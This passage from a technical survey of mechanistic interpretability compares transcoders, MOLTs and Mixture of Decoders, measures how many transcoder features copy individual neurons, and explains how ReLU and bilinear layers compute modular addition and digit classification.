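MOLTs also responded to small changes in their input more like the original layers did. In a different model, with 18 layers, their Jacobian alignment was substantially higher than that of transcoders with the same number of active units. The transcoders' alignment fell as they grew, while the MOLTs' alignment was more stable. This is unsurprising given the difference in rank, since a few active transforms can have a combined rank in the hundreds.

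It is usually easy to see when a transform is active (one responds to full stops, for example, and another to Spanish text), but harder to determine what its matrix does. Lindsey and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders before and after the layer and looked for the pairs of features that each transform connects most strongly. The results were difficult to interpret, probably because many strong connections never matter in practice. They had more success labelling the edges of attribution graphs with the transforms that carry them, but many edges went through transforms for common words such as "is", and some transforms seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform linking a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

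### A mixture that keeps the dense neurons

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, independently developed a similar layer, the Mixture of Decoders:

MxD(x) = Σ aₙWₙᵀz

The coefficients aₙ are sparse, so only a few of the matrices Wₙ are used at a time. To save parameters, each Wₙ is a shared matrix D with each output coordinate rescaled by its own factor. If none of these factors is zero, Wₙ has the same rank as D. For GPT-2 Small, separate matrices for all 21,490 experts would need about 51 billion parameters, but with the shared matrix the whole layer has 38 million.

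The important difference from a MOLT is z. A MOLT applies its matrices to the residual stream, but here they act on the hidden vector of a newly trained MLP with as many neurons as the original, nearly all of them active. Because the matrices share D, the formula reduces to

MxD(x) = (Σ aₙcₙ) ⊙ (Dᵀz)

where cₙ holds the factors for expert n. In other words, the layer computes an ordinary dense MLP output and then rescales its coordinates, and only the rescaling is sparse. The thousands of neurons that make the original layer hard to read are still there.

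This helps to explain the method's accuracy. In four models of up to 3 billion parameters, substituting a Mixture of Decoders damaged the model's predictions less than substituting a transcoder or skip transcoder, at every level of sparsity. Individual experts were about as good as transcoder features at detecting topics and steering the model's text. Oldfield and colleagues consider the low loss some evidence of faithfulness, but the transcoder that memorised p also had accurate outputs. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low-rank transforms have narrower, more readable roles than full-rank experts, but had not yet compared the two.

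### Transcoder features that copy neurons

A transcoder could also match the original's mechanism by learning its neurons. To measure how often this happens, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each feature's encoder direction with the neurons' input directions, w_up + w_gate and w_up − w_gate, and its decoder direction with the neurons' output directions. They counted a feature as a copy of a neuron if its encoder and decoder directions both matched that neuron's, with cosine similarities above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7.

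The table gives the share of neuron copies among all features and among active ones. The two middle columns use a threshold of 0.6 and are measured two-thirds of the way through each model. The last column uses a threshold of 0.7 and averages over the second half of the layers.

| Model | Share of features | Share of activations | Share of activations, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
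| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |

Copies make up so much of the activity because, on average, they fire more than ten times as often as other features. By the stricter measure, they account for more than half of the late-layer activations in 7 of the 13 transcoders. They are usually less common in early layers. A copy tends to fire on only about a third of the inputs that strongly activate its neuron, so it can be more selective than the neuron.

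Copies are also common in attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes for every transcoder tested except one, which had about 38%. Features that look like discoveries can also be copies. Earlier work found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track how far along a line of text the model is, which helps it predict line breaks. Of the eight clearest such features in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, seven followed the behaviour of a single neuron. Most of the features involved in addition in Llama 3.1 8B are copies too.

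### Which features match the layer's Jacobian?

Since a transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active feature, Shabalin and Piotrowski could calculate the alignment of any group of features separately. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3 with the original layer. The neuron copies alone also had an alignment of about 0.3, while all the other features together had only about 0.05.

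An alignment of 0.3 is low. Even with the best rescaling, the transcoder's Jacobian accounts for only 9% (0.3²) of the sum of squared entries in the original layer's Jacobian. For the features that are not copies, the figure is 0.25%.

A sparse substitute can't reach 1 because its rank is limited. If a layer's Jacobian had three independent components with strengths 3, 2 and 1, a substitute of rank 1 could reach at most 3/√(9 + 4 + 1), or 0.80. Shabalin and Piotrowski computed this maximum for the real layers and compared it with the score from keeping only the layer's most active neurons, as many as the transcoder had active features. The neurons needed no training and achieved most of the maximum score. In late layers, they scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

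Neurons have an advantage in this test because the layer's Jacobian is exactly the sum of their contributions. But a transcoder feature that represented a real combination of neurons should also improve the match, and the features that aren't copies of neurons improve it very little.

However, alignment measures only the response to very small changes. As with attribution patching, the slope at one input may be a poor predictor of the effect of removing a concept or replacing a word, because such changes switch neurons on and off. A transcoder with a poor Jacobian could still predict the effects of large interventions reasonably well. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test this, and they measured alignment only for JumpReLU transcoders.

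### Training the same transcoder twice

If a feature reflects something in the model, it should reappear when researchers train the transcoder again from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, using TopK transcoders with 64 active features. They called a feature stable if the other run contained a feature with similar encoder and decoder directions.

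| Features in the transcoder | Stable | Neuron copies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only doubled the number of stable features. The largest transcoder has 22,000 stable features, which make up about 2% of its features and account for 14% of its activations. The layer itself has 20,480 units, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, so the extra width revealed little that was both new and reproducible.

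Most stable features in the smaller transcoders were neuron copies, but this was not true for other training methods. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had about 67,000 stable ones and only 13,000 neuron copies, so more than 50,000 features reappeared without matching any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these features, which are the best reason to doubt that transcoders reliably find only neuron copies.

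Part of the instability comes from incomplete training. After 15,000 steps, the features in the TopK transcoders that weren't copies of neurons still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting directions, while the neuron copies had almost no similarity to theirs. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the features that still fired had moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they were copies.

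Initialization can also produce features that copy neurons. When the researchers initialized each encoder direction near a neuron's input direction, the share of features that ended up with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss sooner. The faster training shows that neuron directions are a good place to start. The higher share doesn't show that training would reach them from other starting points, because many features in these transcoders stay close to where they begin.

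### Using the neurons as the replacement

If most of what transcoders get right comes from neurons, a researcher could skip the transcoder and keep only each layer's most active neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski first tried this in Gemma 3 4B by zeroing all but the top few dozen neurons in each layer, but the remaining neurons estimated the layer's output less accurately than its average output did.

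They then multiplied the pruned output by one trained matrix per layer. With this correction, the replacement model's predictions were closer to the original's, by KL divergence, than those of a transcoder-based model, but the transcoders reconstructed the layers' outputs much better. Both results held across the models they tested. Adding a linear path from the layer's input, as in a skip transcoder, improved reconstruction but not KL divergence. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

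The comparison may be biased towards the neurons, because the researchers trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence. Similar fine-tuning also improved transcoders' predictions in the joint replication by five organisations, though it lowered their replacement score. Google's transcoders had a better replacement score than pruned neurons with the same number of active units.

Transcoders can also represent concepts that no single neuron does, such as the phrase "social security". In Gemma 3 4B, the phrase appeared in the most activating text for 75.6% of the chosen features and for none of the chosen neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, the result depended on how the transcoder was trained. The share was 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder, which must reconstruct the output from subsets of its features as well as from all of them. It was only 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder and 0.6% for neurons,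 although the TopK features classified the phrases about as well as the Matryoshka features did.

A prompt that asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" shows how a transcoder can improve on neurons. Three neurons in layer 22 are active, and none of them stands for "red" alone:

- One responds to "red" and "transparent".
- One responds to many words for colours.
- One responds to similar-sounding tokens, such as "ted", "teddy" and "red".

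A feature that fires only when the first two neurons are both active would exclude "transparent" and "blue" but keep "red". One TopK transcoder contained features whose strongest activations were all on "red" and whose weights resembled such combinations. One of these features had a decoder direction close to 0.68 times that of the first neuron plus 0.38 times that of the second, with small contributions from two others. The combination had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone.

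This is a single example, and Google's transcoder had only neuron copies in the corresponding graph. Shabalin and Piotrowski are also unsure whether the original model uses features like "red" or the word pairs. This doubt doesn't apply to neurons or to methods that decompose a layer's own weights, since neurons and weights are certainly parts of the model.

### Larger changes to the input

A paraphrase changes the input much more than a Jacobian can describe. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how paraphrases affect the features a researcher would read. They compared the 20 most active features before and after a change, dividing the number in both lists by the number in at least one. For transcoders in Gemma 2 2B, this overlap averaged 0.57 when they replaced one word with a synonym (about 14 or 15 of the 20 features remained) and 0.31 when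 a language model rephrased the sentence (about 9 or 10 remained).

A small change in a request's wording can change which features are most active, which is a problem for anyone who uses features to screen requests. In one example, the most active features concern cultivating a pathogen, but after a small change of wording they concern workplace culture.

However, the change in features may accurately reflect a change in GPT-2. The model itself predicted a different next token after 21% of the one-word substitutions, so its internal computation must have changed too. A fairer test is whether the transcoder and the original layer still agree after the change. Ladner and Althoff therefore defined a substitute as δ-equivalent to a layer on a set of inputs if, for every input in the set, each coordinate of the two outputs differs by at most δ. For each sentence, they used the smallest convex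 set that contains the layer's inputs for all the sentence's paraphrases.

Testing every point in such a set is impossible, but verification software can prove an upper limit on the largest difference, and searching for bad cases gives a lower limit. In GPT-2, both limits rose towards the later layers and were generally higher for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders. The largest difference must therefore be substantial, even if the software's upper limit is imprecise.

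The gap is harder to interpret for real text because the convex set also includes vectors between the paraphrases that no sentence may ever produce. δ is also an absolute difference, so some of the rise could come from larger activations in later layers. Still, the approach led to a better substitute. Fine-tuning a GPT-2 autoencoder to do well in the worst case cut the proven limit by about 90% and left it with fewer active features. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would survive every change in the set.

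### Shortcuts through cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom to depart from the original, because one feature can write to many layers at once. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this with a small network they built by hand. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

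e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). If a = 1 and b = −1, then e is 1. If c and d also differ, either g or h is 1, so e + f + g + h is 2 and the output is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum is 1 and the output is 0.

With a strong enough sparsity penalty, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer. The resulting circuit goes directly from the inputs to the answer, but the original network fails if the connection between its layers is cut. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered both steps of the computation.

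The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. It usually depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one vector. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a concatenated length of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write to one layer have a total length of 4. Writing to another layer therefore adds less to the penalty than activating another feature there.

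This toy network has only 16 possible inputs, which makes a lookup table unusually easy to learn, but Lange and colleagues found signs of the same behaviour in language models. Their cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas separate transcoders spread their active features evenly across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the direct contributions to the model's top prediction came from cross-layer features in the first two layers. With separate transcoders, the contributions built up steadily from layer to layer.

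Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in two cross-layer transcoders, where features that write more to later layers tend to resemble individual neurons less (correlations of −0.59 to −0.93). That fits the idea of a shortcut, but a concept that the model really computes across several layers wouldn't resemble a single neuron either.

The choice of transcoder can change the explanation of a behaviour. Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" from memory in the MIT software licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". In the cross-layer graph, the prediction appears to come almost entirely from features for individual early tokens, as if the model relied only on memorisation. Separate transcoders also show general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features fired on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 control texts, and suppressing them made the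 model predict "selling" instead. The model's true circuit for this sentence is unknown, but the intervention suggests that it includes the verb features. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph.

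## Can the non-linear step itself be explained exactly?

A substitute layer always leaves some doubt about whether the original works the same way. Explaining the original's own neurons would remove that doubt. Researchers have come closest to this in small networks that only add two whole numbers a and b modulo p, meaning they output the remainder after dividing a + b by p. With p = 12, as on a clock, 10 + 3 gives 1.

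### Numbers as points on circles

Such a network often learns to place the numbers on a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos ka, sin ka), where k = 2πf/p. The frequency f is the whole number of times the sequence from 0 to p − 1 goes round the circle.

Suppose the network has somehow computed cos(k(a+b)) and sin(k(a+b)). It can then score every possible answer c with a linear layer, because

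cos(k(a+b−c)) = cos(k(a+b)) cos(kc) + sin(k(a+b)) sin(kc)

and cos(kc) and sin(kc) are fixed numbers that the layer can store as weights. The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others. With p = 59 and f = 1, though, the runner-up scores 0.994, so networks add up the scores from several frequencies. With the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, which one trained network uses, the correct answer scores 4 and no other answer scores above 1.9.

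### Why a linear layer cannot add angles

The hard part is getting cos(k(a+b)) from separate sines and cosines of a and b. The identity

cos(k(a+b)) = cos ka cos kb − sin ka sin kb

contains products, and a linear map only adds. Whatever weights it has, its output is some function of a plus some function of b. Any such function F satisfies

F(0, 0) + F(6, 6) = F(0, 6) + F(6, 0)

On a 12-hour clock with f = 1, cos(k(a+b)) is 1 for the two pairs on the left and −1 for the two on the right, so the sides are 2 and −2.

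A linear map can't even approximate the target. For any fixed a, cos(k(a+b)) averages to zero over all values of b, so it is uncorrelated with every function of a alone. The same holds with a and b swapped. The best linear fit over all pairs is therefore the constant zero, which has an R² of 0, as does the flat line fitted to |x| between −1 and 1.

### The clock and the pizza

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. They wanted to understand grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. The trained network used five frequencies. For each frequency k, the researchers found one direction in the neurons' activations that tracks cos(k(a+b)) and another that tracks sin(k(a+b)),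 with 93–98% of the variance explained. Keeping only these ten directions halved the loss, and removing them made the network do worse than guessing.

They also approximated 433 of the neurons by quadratic polynomials in the sines and cosines of one frequency, and substituting the polynomials raised the loss by only 3%. But this fit doesn't explain why a layer of ReLUs, which don't multiply their inputs, produces products.

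Attention can multiply, since its weights depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore called the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the clock, and asked what happens in a transformer whose attention weights are constant. Training then led to a different algorithm, which they called the pizza. The network averages the two points, and their midpoint is

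(m cos s, m sin s)

where s = k(a+b)/2 and m = cos(k(a−b)/2). This vector has half the angle of the answer (or points exactly the opposite way, if m is negative). The MLP layer doubles the angle, which gives the scores

|cos(k(a−b)/2)| cos(k(a+b−c))

When Zhong and colleagues reduced a network of this kind to a single circle, the formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The extra factor is a weakness because it is close to zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 but a different sum. With one circle, the network's accuracy was only 32.8%.

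To explain the doubling, Zhong and colleagues pointed out that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t (at 22.5 degrees, it gives 0.54 instead of 0.71), and that two ReLUs can compute an absolute value. Trained networks use many more neurons. For one circle of a related network, they printed the weights of all 44 neurons involved. They evaluated the sum at different angles t and found that it closely follows 8 cos(2t + 2). This shows what the neurons compute together, but doesn't explain why their weights produce a cosine.

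Circles are also not the only solution. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers in the main experiments passed a strict test for circular embeddings.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explained the ReLU layer of a pizza network. They trained a one-layer transformer with constant attention and 512 neurons to add modulo p = 59, using 80% of the input pairs, until it answered all 3,481 pairs correctly. They then trained 150 more transformers from different random starts.

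In their main network, nearly every neuron works with one frequency. That frequency accounts for over 96% of the variance in most neurons' inputs, and over 98% of the variance in most neurons' output weights. Apart from its overall size, the weighted sum that enters a neuron is

cos(k(a−b)/2) cos(s + φ), where s = k(a+b)/2

The phase φ is an angle that differs from neuron to neuron. Each neuron's output weight for answer c is proportional to cos(kc + 2φ), so the output phase is twice the input phase. The match is very close, with an R² above 0.99 for frequency 12.

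The first factor is the same for all neurons of a frequency. Because ReLU(rz) = r ReLU(z) for positive r, its size can move outside the sum as |cos(k(a−b)/2)|. What remains is a sum over neurons of

ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ)

For example, suppose there are eight neurons with evenly spaced phases, and that ka is 20 degrees and kb is 40 degrees. Then s is 30 degrees and the correct answer is at 60 degrees.

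| Phase φ | ReLU(cos(s + φ)) | Output weight for the correct answer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 45° | 0.26 | −0.87 | −0.22 |
| 90° to 225° (four neurons) | 0 | – | 0 |
| 270° | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 315° | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The products add up to 0.80. We can picture each one as the height of a rectangle that covers an eighth of the circle, or π/4 in radians. The total area is then 0.62. As the number of neurons grows, the rectangles fill the area under a smooth curve, and the total approaches the integral

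∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c))

taken over the full circle. For the correct answer this is 0.67, so eight neurons already come within about 6%. For an answer on the opposite side of the circle, they give −0.62 instead of −0.67.

The real network has an average of 128 neurons per frequency, and their output weights also vary in size, which makes some rectangles wider than others. *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, a poster by Yip, Agrawal and Gross on the same work, explains that they could not describe the 128 neurons compactly one by one, so they treated the layer as an approximation of an infinitely wide one. The phases don't need to be evenly spaced for this. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, which is close to what independent random phases would give.

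### Where the two-thirds comes from

To evaluate the integral, let θ = s + φ and u = k(a+b−c). The output weight becomes

cos(2θ − u) = cos 2θ cos u + sin 2θ sin u

ReLU(cos θ) has the same value at θ and −θ, while sin 2θ changes sign, so the sine term integrates to zero. This leaves cos u multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on the input:

∫ ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ dθ

The ReLU is active only between −π/2 and π/2, where the integrand is cos θ cos 2θ = ½(cos θ + cos 3θ). Over that range, cos θ integrates to 2 and cos 3θ integrates to −⅔, so the result is ½(2 − ⅔) = ⅔.

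The same number appears in the Fourier series of ReLU(cos θ), which writes it as a sum of waves:

ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + ½ cos θ + (2/3π) cos 2θ − (2/15π) cos 4θ + …

Applying a ReLU to a pure wave adds waves of higher frequencies, including one at double the original frequency, cos 2θ, with coefficient 2/(3π). Only this wave contributes to the output, because every other term in the series integrates to zero against the doubled output phases. If the factor cos(k(a−b)/2) is negative, θ shifts by half a turn, which leaves cos 2θ unchanged, so the result still holds.

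### The linear half cancels out

ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2. When z = cos θ, the linear term is ½ cos θ, which integrates to zero against cos 2θ over the full circle, so the entire ⅔ comes from the absolute value term.

Two neurons whose phases differ by half a turn show why. They receive opposite inputs, but their output weights are equal, because doubling half a turn gives a full turn. Their sum is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, since the linear parts, x/2 and −x/2, cancel.

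This is the worst case for a global linear approximation. Each neuron is on for half of the circle, so replacing it with its average slope of ½ keeps exactly the part that cancels and discards the part that contributes to the output. Looking at neurons one at a time doesn't explain the layer either, because about half of a frequency's neurons are active on any input, and the output depends on how their phases are related.

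He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, directly tested the role of the linear half. They trained an attention-free network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons to do addition modulo 23, then replaced the ReLU with another function without retraining.

| Function after training | Accuracy | Turns cos θ into a wave of double frequency? |
|---|---|---|
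| ReLU(x) | 100% | Yes |
| \|x\| | 100% | Yes |
| x² | 100% | Yes |
| eˣ | 100% | Yes |
| x | 4.1% | No |
| x³ | 3.6% | No |

Guessing would give 4.3%. x³ fails even though it is non-linear, because it turns cos θ into ¾ cos θ + ¼ cos 3θ, which has no wave at double the frequency. These weights therefore need a non-linear function with an even part, such as |x| or x².

### A proof that costs less than checking every input

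A network with 3,481 possible inputs can be run on all of them. This shows exactly what the network does, but requires no understanding of how. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this exhaustive check as a baseline for judging explanations. They count an explanation as good if it helps to prove a tight bound on the model's performance with much less computation than checking every input.

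The researchers tested their approach on 151 small transformers without MLP layers, each trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They wrote proofs that relied to different degrees on their explanation of the model.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Analyse the model's parts separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of each part | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

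The shortest of these proofs takes about 67 million times less computation than running every input, but guarantees much less. A proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, which makes it a stricter test than ablation. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), this approach can assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. By this standard, the printed list of 44 neurons explains nothing, since using it takes as much computation as running the neurons.

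Yip and colleagues applied the standard to the pizza network. The rectangles lie under a curve whose slope is never steeper than 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's phase, the curve differs from the height of that neuron's rectangle by at most 2d. Adding up these differences over all rectangles gives an upper limit on the total error. The calculation uses only the phases and widths, not a, b or c, so one pass through the neurons covers all inputs, in a number of steps proportional to 512 + 59. Running the layer on every pair instead takes about 228 million multiplications for each of its two weight matrices.

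The table shows the error relative to the average size of the integral. The bound includes a small allowance for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from checking every input | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Predicting zero for every input would give an average relative error of 1, so bounds below 1 show that the explanation accounts for part of the computation. The bounds are still 10 to 16 times larger than the actual errors. Part of this gap comes from irregular phases, since the same method would give a bound of about 0.18 for 128 evenly spaced neurons of equal weight. The rest arises because the method can't account for errors cancelling between neighbouring rectangles, although many do in practice.

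The bounds also cover only the main computation. Yip and colleagues list several other terms that a complete proof would need, such as the MLP's constants and what remains of the linear half when the phases are irregular. The bounds therefore don't prove that the network adds correctly, which is easy to establish by running it. Yip and colleagues have shown that their explanation accounts for most of what the ReLUs contribute, and have proved a weaker version of this with little computation.

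The explanation doesn't fit every network. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. For 82% of the 358 frequencies these networks use, the actual errors were all below 0.1, and the median bound for that 82% was 0.47.

### What the linear half does after all

The pizza formula describes the network's final scores less well than one would expect. It explains 86% of their variance, whereas the clock formula, which lacks the factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)|, explains 98%. When Yip and colleagues counted only the contribution of the absolute values, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 85%.

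The difference comes from a weak second wave in each neuron's input, usually at twice the main frequency and with a phase of about 2φ plus half a turn. This wave already has the doubled frequency that the output weights select, so the linear half passes it on. It adds a term proportional to

−cos(k(a−b)) cos(k(a+b−c))

When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, cos(k(a−b)) is close to −1, and the term raises the correct answer's score where the pizza algorithm fails. When a and b are equal, the term lowers that score, but the correct answer already leads by a wide margin. The term averages to zero over all pairs with the same sum. This is consistent with the argument against linear maps, since the linear half cannot compute the sum but can make the correct answer's margin more even across pairs.

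It also means that we cannot tell a clock from a pizza by scores alone. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, looked at the inputs to the neurons in hundreds of trained networks. These inputs formed the same disc with ordinary attention, which was supposed to produce clocks, as with constant attention. This is expected if the network adds the two points instead of multiplying them. One of the networks they examined was a clock model published by Zhong and colleagues. They conclude that the clock does not occur naturally in practice. Their evidence is strong for the step before the ReLUs in one-layer networks, but it doesn't rule out that a few networks multiply in attention. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise argues that the various architectures share one algorithm.

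### Other networks and other operations

A network can also receive a and b through separate weights, so that each neuron has two input phases, φ₁ and φ₂. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if these phases are random and the output phase is φ₁ + φ₂, the probability of a correct prediction approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The doubled phase is the special case in which φ₁ and φ₂ are equal. Independent phases have an advantage, because averaging over their difference removes the dependence on a − b, and with it the weakness for opposite points. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) gives similar proofs for idealised ReLU networks whose weights follow cosine or square waves. Both results concern networks with prescribed weights, so they show that the mechanism can work but don't establish that training always finds it.

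He and colleagues also found single frequencies, doubled phases and evenly distributed phases in their trained ReLU network, and derived an exact formula for an idealised version of it. The formula assumes that the activation function is x², that every frequency has the same number of neurons, and that their phases balance. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, it gives a high peak at the correct answer, 8, and two false peaks half as high at 6 and 10, which are 2 × 3 and 2 × 5. All other answers get the same low score. The false peaks come from the pizza factor, and they don't affect the prediction as long as the correct peak is higher.

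The same paper explains how training produces the doubled phase, again for x² and for small initial weights. At first, each neuron mixes all frequencies, each with its own input phase φ and output phase ψ. Training rotates the phases until ψ equals 2φ, and a frequency grows faster the closer it is to this alignment. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned soon outgrows the others and dominates the neuron.

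*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the neurons of a transformer that multiplies modulo a prime again separate cleanly by frequency when the numbers are arranged by their exponents as powers of a fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents: 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. Multiplication had seemed to require a less interpretable algorithm because the weights contained nearly all frequencies when the numbers were analysed in the wrong order.

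All of this depends on knowing the right variables in advance. To turn a sum over neurons into an integral, a researcher has to order the neurons so that the response changes only slightly from one to the next, and the output weights have to act as the widths of the steps. In modular addition, the neurons can be ordered by phase. No such ordering is known for an ordinary MLP layer in a language model, even though some neurons in large models respond periodically to numbers. Yip and colleagues hope that parts of the method will work on layers without a neat formula, but they call it highly labour-intensive and expect it to need automation before it is useful in practice.

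Proofs are also harder for deep models. Gross and colleagues found that the total effect of small, apparently random errors in different components is hard to bound, because a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination. The resulting guarantee can be useless even when the actual errors are tiny.

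## Can an MLP layer be understood from its weights?

Researchers can analyse a layer that only multiplies without the ordering of neurons on which Yip and colleagues relied. The bilinear layer, which Shazeer found almost as good as SwiGLU, is

MLP(x) = W_out [(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)]

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, pointed out that a bilinear layer can be written exactly using only linear operations and a third-order tensor (a three-dimensional table of numbers), even though the layer is not linear, since doubling its input x multiplies the output by four. Sharkey wanted to extend the path analysis of attention-only transformers to models with MLP layers. More speculatively, Sharkey hoped that researchers could study how a layer builds its features instead of having to list an enormous number of them.

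### A table of pairs

Let wᵢ and vᵢ be the i-th rows of W and V, and uᵢ the output direction of neuron i. Choose a direction t in the layer's output, such as the one that raises the score of a particular answer. The layer's output along t is

t · MLP(x) = Σ (t · uᵢ)(wᵢ · x)(vᵢ · x) = xᵀQx

with Q = Σ (t · uᵢ) wᵢvᵢᵀ. The entry in row j and column k of Q is the weight that the layer gives to the product xⱼxₖ. Computing Q takes no data and involves no approximation.

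Since xⱼxₖ and xₖxⱼ are the same number, only the sum of the two matching entries matters. We can therefore replace Q with the symmetric matrix ½(Q + Qᵀ). A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λⱼ and perpendicular eigenvectors qⱼ of length 1, which give

xᵀQx = Σ λⱼ (qⱼ · x)²

No products of different eigenvectors remain, so each eigenvector contributes to the output separately. An eigenvector is a pattern that the layer compares with the input, and its eigenvalue determines how much a match raises or lowers the output.

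The simplest case is a single neuron that computes x₁x₂, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The symmetric matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

| Input | Term for (1, 1) | Term for (1, −1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
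| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When each input is 0 or 1, the neuron acts as an AND gate, because the two terms cancel unless both inputs are 1. Because the terms are squares, an eigenvector responds equally to a pattern and to its opposite, a drawback shown in the last row. The same identity gave SwiGLU neurons two input directions, but it holds exactly and for every input here, whereas there it held only approximately and only with the gate open.

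Leaving out eigenvalues smaller than ε in absolute value changes the output along t by at most ε|x|², because the squares (qⱼ · x)² add up to at most |x|². A least-squares fit has no such guarantee for inputs outside the data it was fitted to.

### Strokes, edges and negations

*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) introduced the eigenvector method for bilinear layers. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues applied it to image and language models in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024). Their image classifiers had one bilinear layer. For each MNIST digit, they set t to the direction that raises that digit's score.

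Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large enough to matter, and keeping a handful of eigenvectors per digit preserved almost all of the accuracy. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors match the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two match the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors mostly match shapes that rule out a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. In classifiers of clothing images, the strongest eigenvectors detect edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. When the researchers retrained a digit classifier from a different random start, its top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 with those of the original.

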